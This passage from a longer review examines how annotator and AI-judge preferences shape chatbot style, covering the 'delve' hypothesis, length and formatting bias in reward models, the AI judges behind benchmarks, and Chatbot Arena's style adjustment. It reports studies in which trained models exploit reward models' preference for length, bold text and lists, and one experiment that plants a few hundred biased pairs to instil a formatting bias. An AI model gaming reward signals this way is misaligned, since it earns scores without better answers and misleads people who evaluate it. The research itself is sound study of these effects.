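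Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference is a score gap of only about 0.1. The authors argue that such slight preferences can add up over a large training set. They report the result as highly significant on a chi-square test, but that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. It also gives 52.4%, but it tests whether that figure differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 56%. The preference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

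The experiment also had no comparison group from the United States or Britain, so it can't show whether African readers like these words more than other readers do. Juzek and Ward leave this open, but suggest that the annotators' age could matter, since most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Annotators in a hurry might also use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality, whatever their dialect.

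People's reactions to "delve" itself are now difficult to test. Juzek and Ward (2024) ran a smaller experiment with 201 people in India. When one of two abstracts had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had learned to associate the word with chatbots. If so, we can't find out what annotators thought of "delve" in 2022 by asking people today.

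### The closing of Remotasks

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for traces of the annotators in the models instead. The study uses an outside event as a natural experiment. On 7 March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, a gig-work platform run by the large data-labelling company Scale AI. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before they lost access, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than four months after. Chooi skipped Llama 3, which came out only six weeks after the cutoff and could still have involved Nigerian annotators.

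If Nigerian annotators influenced Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training (everything that turns a base model into a chat model) should have shifted Llama 2, but not Llama 3.1, toward Nigerian English. Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer two standard sets of chatbot test prompts, producing about 220,000 to 260,000 words per model. Chooi compared these answers with 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a sample of several million words from a corpus of American English.

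To compare two bodies of text, Chooi counted every pair of neighbouring words, such as "of the", and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of frequencies:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)}+\frac12\sum_i Q(i)\log_2\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}}$$

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of word pair i in the two texts, and M(i) is the average of the two shares. The distance is 0 if the texts use all word pairs equally often and 1 if they have no word pair in common. For each model, Chooi then subtracted the distance to Nigerian English from the distance to US English:

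$$\Delta = \text{JSD}(\text{model},\text{US})-\text{JSD}(\text{model},\text{Nigeria})$$

The effect of post-training is Δ for the chat model minus Δ for the base model. This is a difference-in-differences design, so anything that affects the base and chat versions equally cancels out. A positive result means the model became closer to Nigerian English relative to US English.

| Model | Distance to US English | Distance to Nigerian English | Δ |
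|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The effect is +0.0033 for Llama 2 and −0.0016 for Llama 3.1, in the directions the hypothesis predicts. The two base models start from the same Δ.

Post-training moved Llama 2 further from both US English (by 0.0066) and Nigerian English (by 0.0033). Chooi describes the model as having "moved toward Nigerian English", which is true only relative to its larger move away from US English. The study gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether another run with the same prompts would reproduce differences this small.

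Before any annotator had been involved, both base models were already closer to the Nigerian texts by 0.0149, more than four times the effect for Llama 2. This is probably because the two corpora contain different kinds of writing, which Chooi lists as a key limitation. Models trained mostly on web text seem unlikely to write more like Nigerians than like Americans. Subtracting the base model's result doesn't fully remove this problem, because if post-training makes a model write more like a report, the model will move closer to whichever corpus contains more reports.

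### Contractions

To find which word pairs accounted for the shift, Chooi scored each pair by multiplying two numbers: how much more common the pair is in the Nigerian corpus than in the US corpus, and how much more its frequency rose in Llama 2's post-training than in Llama 3.1's. A pair can score high because it is typical of both Nigerian English and post-trained Llama 2, or of both US English and post-trained Llama 3.1, so Chooi listed the two groups separately.

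The top ten for Nigerian English and Llama 2 include "it is" and "is not", while the top ten for US English and Llama 3.1 include "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi links the uncontracted forms to the status of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn English at school and formality is a sign of education. The link is plausible, but Chooi also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college said they used contractions in writing, and the annotators may well be young too.

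The other items on the two lists suggest a difference in genre. The American list contains "i was", "and then" and "do you", which are typical of stories and conversation, while the Nigerian list contains "such as", "should be" and "by the", which are typical of reports and essays. Contractions are also more common in stories and conversation than in reports and essays, in any variety of English.

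Chooi rejects the idea that post-training simply makes models more formal, because Llama 3.1 should then have avoided contractions too. But the score only compares the two models with each other. "It's a" would appear on the American list even if both models used it less after post-training, as long as Llama 2's use fell further. Even if Llama 3.1 did use more contractions, the reason could be that Meta decided to give it a more conversational tone.

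Work on other models suggests that post-training can reduce informality without Nigerian annotators. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models whose developers had published a version after each training stage. They sent each model the same requests in informal and standard English and measured whether its replies differed to match. Preference training made the models less responsive to informal wording in all ten families, though in the family they describe in most detail, replies still adapted to formal requests. One of the ten is Zephyr, whose preference labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, although GPT-4 could have learned its own preferences from human annotators. The test measures how far a model adapts to its user, which isn't the same as how many contractions it uses. Llama 2 can't be compared stage by stage in this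 way because Meta released only the base and final versions.

### Counting "delve"

Chooi also counted "delve" in all six bodies of text. The last column converts the counts into rates.

| Text | Occurrences | Word pairs in total | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
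| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

"Delve" is four times as common in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, which fits Hern's claim. However, all five occurrences could come from just two or three writers. Post-training made the word eight times as frequent in Llama 2 and six times as frequent in Llama 3.1. Someone who believed the Nigerian explanation could point to the larger increase in Llama 2.

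That comparison depends on a single occurrence of "delve". If the Llama 2 base model had used the word twice instead of once, its increase would have been fourfold, smaller than Llama 3.1's. With so few occurrences, even if post-training had raised the rate by the same factor in both models, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to Llama 2 about two times in three. The counts may also overstate the evidence, because they are counts of word pairs, and a word in the middle of a sentence normally belongs to two pairs.

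The final rates fit the hypothesis less well, because Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, uses "delve" more than Llama 2 does. If those annotators were the main source of the word, removing them should have made it rarer. But chance could produce a difference of 12 against 7, and the word could also have reached Llama 3.1 by another route, such as training text written by an earlier chatbot. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" from these numbers. They do offer some evidence against the explanation that the word came from web text. The base models, which had learned from the web but not from annotators, used it at rates much closer to that of the American corpus than the chat models did.

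Comparing rates this low requires far more text. At Llama 2's rate of about 31 per million, ten million words would contain about 300 occurrences, enough to measure a difference between models properly. Generating that much text is easy, but it would only show which model uses the word more, not why.

### Who labelled Llama 2?

The design assumes that Nigerians labelled data for Llama 2, which is an inference. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI and mentions that Meta later bought 49% of the company, but that purchase came in 2025 and doesn't show who worked on a model released in 2023. Even if Scale AI did the work, its Nigerian workers may not have been assigned to it. Remotasks offered many kinds of jobs. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting and media labelling alongside AI training, and Gold mentions labels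 for the laser scans that cars use to sense their surroundings. Developers rarely disclose their annotators' countries, so outsiders can't check whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2.

The closure is also an imprecise dividing line, because Meta could have collected some of Llama 3.1's preference data before March 2024 or reused older data. Kenyan and Pakistani workers lost access at the same time, so any effect of the closure might not be due to the loss of Nigerian workers.

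Much else changed between the two models. Meta used reinforcement learning for Llama 2's preference training and DPO for Llama 3's, and Chooi acknowledges that the example answers may have differed too. The Llama 2 model has 13 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 model has 8 billion. Any of these differences could alter a model's style by a few thousandths on the Jensen-Shannon scale.

Chooi suggests a useful check. The closure affected Kenya but not the Philippines, and comparable corpora exist for both countries. If annotators caused the shift, it should also appear for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English. New Zealand, which probably supplied few annotators, could serve as another control. But none of these comparisons would separate the annotators' effect from that of Meta's other changes. Someone would have to train copies of one model on labels from different groups of annotators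 to do that.

### Training on raters from different countries

One small, informal experiment did this with raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM, using only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They then trained a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO. They wanted to know whether a group's writing style, or even its political opinions, would pass to the model through neutral conversations.

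For style, they compared 290 answers from the American and British models on 22 features, such as length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Three features differed reliably, all by small amounts: the American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. About one such difference in 22 would be expected by chance. A classifier using these features identified which model had written an answer 52.7% of the time, while always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

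They found no reliable transfer of opinions. On international survey questions, the American and British models matched their own country's answers slightly better than those of the other three countries, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own country's slightly worse. All four differences were compatible with zero.

The result is only weak evidence against the idea that annotators pass on their style. Six hundred pairs are very few, and the model is tiny by current standards. The raters could also reward a habit only if one of the two model-written answers already had it. The few differences in style are not clearly due to the raters' taste either. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the national datasets differ in subject matter as well as in preferences. Random variation between training runs could also produce such differences, since only one model was trained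 per country. A fair test of the "delve" hypothesis would use the design suggested above for reward models, with Nigerian and American annotators, "delve" in some of the answers, and several training runs per group. Even then, today's annotators may avoid the word because they know its reputation.

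## Length, bold text and lists in public preference datasets

Many preference datasets are public, unlike the labels behind Llama 2. A script can count how often the longer answer or the one with bold text won, and both features are far more common than "delve". Researchers have also trained reward models on altered copies of these datasets, which directly tests whether an imbalance in the pairs becomes a preference in the model.

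### How much of the reward is length?

By 2023, several teams had noticed that preference training made chat models write longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets to measure how much of the apparent improvement from this training came from length alone. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the preference labels came from upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful reply.

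The team trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO (proximal policy optimization). In this form of reinforcement learning, the Llama model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the team grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average scores within each group. If the model had learned to write better answers of a given length, scores would rise within the groups. On WebGPT, such rises made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. The rest came from a shift to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

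| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The high share for Stack is partly an artefact, because answers there were already near the length limit and could not grow much.

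The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chat model only for approaching a target length. This version beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons judged by OpenAI models instead of humans, compared with 58% for the version trained with the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only version did as well as the version trained with the reward model. The judging may have favored longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on WebGPT than length training did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of the time. The team suspect that length training also made the answers more descriptive.

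### Why balancing did not always work

A natural correction is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one in every group. The last rows of the table show three different outcomes.

On Stack, balancing removed the correlation with length, and the resulting chat model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed.

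To find out why, the team tracked the score gap between the chosen and rejected answer in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When the gap was large, the answer with the higher score was usually the longer one, whether it was the chosen or the rejected answer. The team concluded that a small set of easy pairs can dominate what a reward model learns, even in balanced data.

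Balancing also can't remove a correlation between length and score that comes from content. A model that had learned to reward only useful detail would still score longer answers higher on average, because detail adds length. This could explain the correlation that remained on RLCD.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 popular datasets on Hugging Face. They attributed this to human annotators preferring detail, but several of the datasets don't record human choices. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and another dataset takes its preferred answers from GPT-4. The datasets also overlap, since two are versions of UltraFeedback and a third includes it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent datasets would be.

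The same team had GPT-4 answer a set of prompts normally, concisely and in detail. Ten public reward models all gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. When 25 people compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones, they preferred the concise answer 11% of the time and the detailed answer 62% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 16% and 66%.

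Answers lengthened by repeating the same text three times or adding unrelated detail lost to the originals more often than not. This suggests that, at least for GPT-4 as a judge, much of the "length bias" was a preference for more information, which is often reasonable.

### Seven patterns in chosen and rejected answers

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured length as well as bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure" in four collections of preference pairs. The table shows three of the collections, with the figure for chosen answers first and the figure for rejected answers second. Users labelled the pairs from LMSYS-Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots, and GPT-4 labelled the other two collections in the table.

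| | LMSYS-Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Bold | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| List | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| Link | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% | 3.17% / 2.32% |
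| Affirmative opening | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favours these patterns more than people do, and that it favours emojis and links while people don't. The table supports this only in part. The large gap for bold text appears in AlpacaEval but not in UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 labelled both. Lists were about 23% more common among chosen answers in all three collections, regardless of who labelled them. The relative gap for emojis is also larger in the human data than in UltraFeedback.

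The collections also contain different answers to different prompts. AlpacaEval compares 258 models with one GPT-4 model, so its figures partly reflect how much formatting the stronger models used. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score each answer separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The team think this separate scoring made its labels less sensitive to form. To compare people with GPT-4 properly, both would have to label the same pairs.

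### Pairs that differ in one pattern

The team's next test removes most of this ambiguity. They collected answers from seven chat models, picked those that contained a given pattern, and made a second version of each without it. They used 200 such pairs per pattern and recorded how often each judge or reward model preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half a win. At this sample size, a model with no preference would usually score between 43% and 57%.

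| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

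Bold text is the easiest pattern to isolate, because removing the markers leaves every word in place, whereas removing a link may remove information. The version without the pattern is always the edited one, so any damage from the editing inflates the measured preference for the pattern, as in Reber and colleagues' test with typing errors. GPT-4 Turbo called a tie in about half of the list pairs and almost always chose the list in the rest.

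FsfairX is informative because its training data are known. It was trained on a mixture of 700,000 public pairs in which bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings were more common among chosen answers, while emojis and exclamation marks were slightly less common. Its preferences match the direction of all six patterns, but not their size. Bold text and lists were each about 38% more common among the chosen answers, yet the model preferred bold in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%.

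The counts don't reliably predict whether Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, prefers answers with or without a given feature. Bold text and emojis were slightly more common among the chosen answers in its data, but it preferred versions without them. Exclamation marks were less common among the chosen answers, but it preferred versions with them 72% of the time. Dataset counts can therefore suggest which features to test, but a model's preferences still have to be measured directly.

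OffsetBias fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several other biases. The model's preference for bold text became weaker but its preference for lists became stronger, so correcting some biases doesn't guarantee that others will shrink.

### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

To test cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues added a bias to the training data. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 had scored one answer clearly higher than the other, and deleted those that contained the pattern under study. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and tested each model on the 200 pairs.

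| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% (about 500) | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% (about 1,000) | not tested | 79.5% |

About 500 pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%, and for lists from 51% to 77.5%. For lists, 100 pairs produced most of the increase.

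This is less surprising given that a reward model learns only from differences between the two answers. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in dozens of ways, any of which could explain the label. In a planted pair, they differ only in the pattern, so the model can predict the label only by scoring the pattern higher. The deletion had also removed every example that might have counteracted this. The experiment shows that a small number of very clear pairs can create a bias in a dataset with no other evidence about formatting. Five hundred ordinary pairs in which lists happen to win would probably have much less effect.

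A reward model trained on the same kind of UltraFeedback pairs, with nothing deleted or added, was also strongly biased. It preferred the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time.

### From the reward model to the chat model

The team then used a reward model with both planted biases (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs) to train a Llama 3 8B model that had so far learned only from example answers. They compared three methods. In offline DPO, the reward model labels one large batch of the model's answers, and training uses that batch. Iterative DPO works in three rounds, and in each round the reward model labels new answers from the latest version of the chat model. PPO also scores new answers throughout training. Zhang and colleagues report these results for the finished models:

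| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

All three methods increased formatting, and the two that kept collecting new answers increased it most. If a model almost never uses bold text, the reward model can rarely reward it. Once the first round has made bold text more common, the answers in more of the next round's pairs differ in their use of it, and each round increases that use further.

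It is unclear how much of this increase came from the planted pairs, because the team report no iterative or PPO run with a reward model trained on the cleaned data. Another group's model, which the team also list, started from the same point and went through iterative DPO with a different reward model and no planted pairs. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the three models in the table.

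The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, and the win rate here is corrected for length. Iterative DPO more than tripled the model's win rate, but it raised the model's score on school mathematics by less than four points and slightly lowered its score on a programming test. The answers may have improved in ways that those tests don't measure, but a GPT-4 judge that tends to pick answers with bold text and lists would also give a more heavily formatted model a higher win rate.

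### Why deletion left some bias

Deleting every example with a pattern removed nearly all of the bias from Zhang and colleagues' reward models. Without deletion, the win rates for the two patterns were 89% and 92.5%. After deletion, the list version won 51% of the time, which is effectively no preference, and the bold version won 57.5%, just outside the range expected by chance. In another run with both patterns deleted, the bold version won 49%. Zhang and colleagues write that deletion doesn't fully remove the bias, but these reward model results are weak evidence for that.

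The chat models provide better evidence. The team used four reward models, including the one trained on the cleaned data, to label answers from the chat version of Llama 3 8B for offline DPO. All four chat models used more bold text and more lists after training, including the one trained on labels from the cleaned-data reward model.

The team don't isolate the reason, but at least two are plausible. The reward model began as a chat model that already formatted its answers heavily, so it may have started with a bias towards formatting. Deleting the examples that would strengthen this bias doesn't add any that would weaken it. Formatted answers may also tend to be longer or better organised, and a reward model can learn from plain prose to score those qualities highly. It would then give many formatted answers higher scores without responding to the formatting itself.

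Deletion also removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. The team instead trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. The team therefore grouped the pairs that contained it and skipped the penalty for the rest. This version brought both preferences close to 50% (50.5% for bold and 53% for lists) and kept safety accuracy at 82.9%.

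### What AI judges penalise

GPT-4's preferences matter for the data as well as for benchmarks, since AI judges label datasets like UltraFeedback. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied such judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models tested, and averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

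The figure for style is less decisive than it looks because the judge produced both numbers. The judge may have picked a winner first and then rated that answer's style as better, since style is vague enough to fit any verdict. The correlations also compare whole models, and a model with better style may be better in other ways.

In their second experiment, the researchers altered one high-scoring model's answers and measured how much its benchmark score fell. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the style and introduced the errors themselves by changing one important fact in each answer.

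| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

A judge that penalizes an unpleasant tone more than a false statement is a poor source of labels. But the changes differ in size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one statement, while compression probably removed useful content too. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have missed many of the errors. Missing an error and penalizing it too little lead to the same bad label, but a stronger judge would fix only the first problem.

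Feuer and colleagues also compared three models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The models' Arena-Hard-Auto scores rose by 5 to 23 points, while their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by one or two. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI-judged win rate improved far more than the scores on tests with fixed answers.

### Newer judges

The exact figures for GPT-4 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter reward models are now out of date, and so are Singhal and colleagues' results with the first Llama. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) repeated the tests of formatting and length on five more recent judges. The formatting pairs had the same content with and without markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists. In the length pairs, one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. Each figure below is the share of verdicts for the formatted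 or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Only some of the models still preferred longer responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Four of the five still strongly preferred formatted responses. GPT-4o was nearly neutral on formatting, although GPT-4 Turbo, also from OpenAI, had strongly favoured bold text.

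Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the AI judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Soumik takes this as proof that the judges' preference is a bias rather than a response to better readability. Two people judging thirty pairs are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap between that rate and those of the most biased judges is too large to be due to sampling error.

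Even these judges are a generation or more behind current models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five current language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text and cost 37 times less. The tests covered padding, emotional tone and answer order, among other things, but not bold text or lists. Every judge received an instruction to ignore length, which a labelling pipeline may not include.

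Swapping the order of the two answers hardly changed the current language models' verdicts, and these models were less biased overall than the cheaper ones. Each cheaper model showed bias in three to eight of the twelve tests. Tone affected them most, as it had GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. If developers choose these models to label preference data because they are cheap, tone could become a stronger spurious signal than length.

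People still reward formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that in votes from a French chatbot arena, answers with more bold text had better odds of winning, even after adjusting for which model wrote them and for other formatting.

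## Chatbot Arena votes and the adjustment for style

The human votes that Zhang and colleagues counted came from Chatbot Arena, a free website open to anyone. *Chatbot Arena (2024)* explains that a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and only then learns the models' names. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley, became the company LMArena, and is now called Arena, with more than 5 million monthly users. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models.

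Voters write their own prompts, unlike most paid annotators. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers April to July 2025, when about a quarter of new prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English. Besides choosing the better answer, voters could declare a tie or call both answers bad.

### Training on the votes

Each vote comes with both answers, so a vote that picks a winner can be used directly as a preference pair. LMSYS (2023), the research group that then ran the site, released 33,000 conversations with votes, and LMArena released another 140,000 in 2025. The operator also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* argues that unequal access to this data lets some developers overfit their models to the Arena's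 particular prompts and voters.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models learn from such votes. They built a smaller arena and had ten AI agents each train a chat model. In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. The team then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training.

The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its model's median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens. Even after adjustment for length and formatting, that model gained 172 points relative to a fixed reference model, more than any other. Some of the gain was probably real, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions. But benchmark results hardly changed across the ten models, and those changes were unrelated to the changes in ratings.

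### Adding style to the rating formula

Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one score per model instead of one per answer. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for four differences between the answers: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

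Here r is a model's strength, z_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. To get z_f, LMSYS first calculates

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The result is rescaled so that z_f = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. The regression fits all the strengths and weights to the votes together, and the strengths give the adjusted ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks (2024)* describes this as finding what people would prefer "if everyone has the same style".

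LMSYS fitted the formula with all four terms, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A weight of 0.249 on length means that, between equally strong models with the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time. This advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In November 2026, only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard.

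LMSYS concluded that length mattered most. The formatting weights are harder to interpret because longer answers usually contain more formatting. Leaving out length more than triples the weight for lists. The weights also vary between datasets. In Huang and colleagues' first round of voting, lists had a weight of 0.29, bold 0.22 and length 0.17. In the second, with retrained models, length had a weight of 0.39 and bold almost zero. Each round had only about a thousand usable votes, so these estimates are imprecise.

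### Two models with equal votes

Suppose two hypothetical models, Plain and Ornate, are compared in 1,000 battles and each wins 500. Their answers are equally long in half of the battles, and Ornate's is one standard deviation longer in the rest. Their formatting never differs.

| Battles | Ornate wins | Plain wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 235 | 265 |
| Ornate longer | 265 | 235 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

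The models get the same rating if the formula has no length term. Once a length term is added, the formula has to give Ornate a 47% chance of winning at equal length and a 53% chance when its answer is longer. This requires a length weight of 0.24, close to Arena's real one, and a strength gap of ln(0.47/0.53) = −0.12, which puts Plain 21 points ahead.

The calculation works because the difference in length varies from battle to battle. If Ornate's answers were always longer by the same amount, we could not use these battles to separate its strength from the effect of length, and would have to estimate the weight from battles between other models.

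Real ties separated in the same way. These five models shared sixth place before LMSYS adjusted the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | Rank after adjusting for length | For formatting | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS introduced the method by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The new ranking matched that experience better, but this is weak evidence that it was more accurate.

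### How Arena uses the adjustment now

The adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. In August 2025, the search leaderboard went back to the unadjusted ranking by default because style affected search votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

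In May 2026, Arena added similar terms for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats with a single model. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

The adjustment changes the ratings but not the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on the released conversations still gets the voters' original preferences, including any for longer responses. But the 2025 release includes token and formatting counts, so developers can make their own correction.

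### When the longer answer is better

Suppose Ornate's answers are longer only when it adds a worked solution that the user needs. The votes in the example could be the same, and the regression would again put Plain ahead. It would count the value of the worked solutions as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

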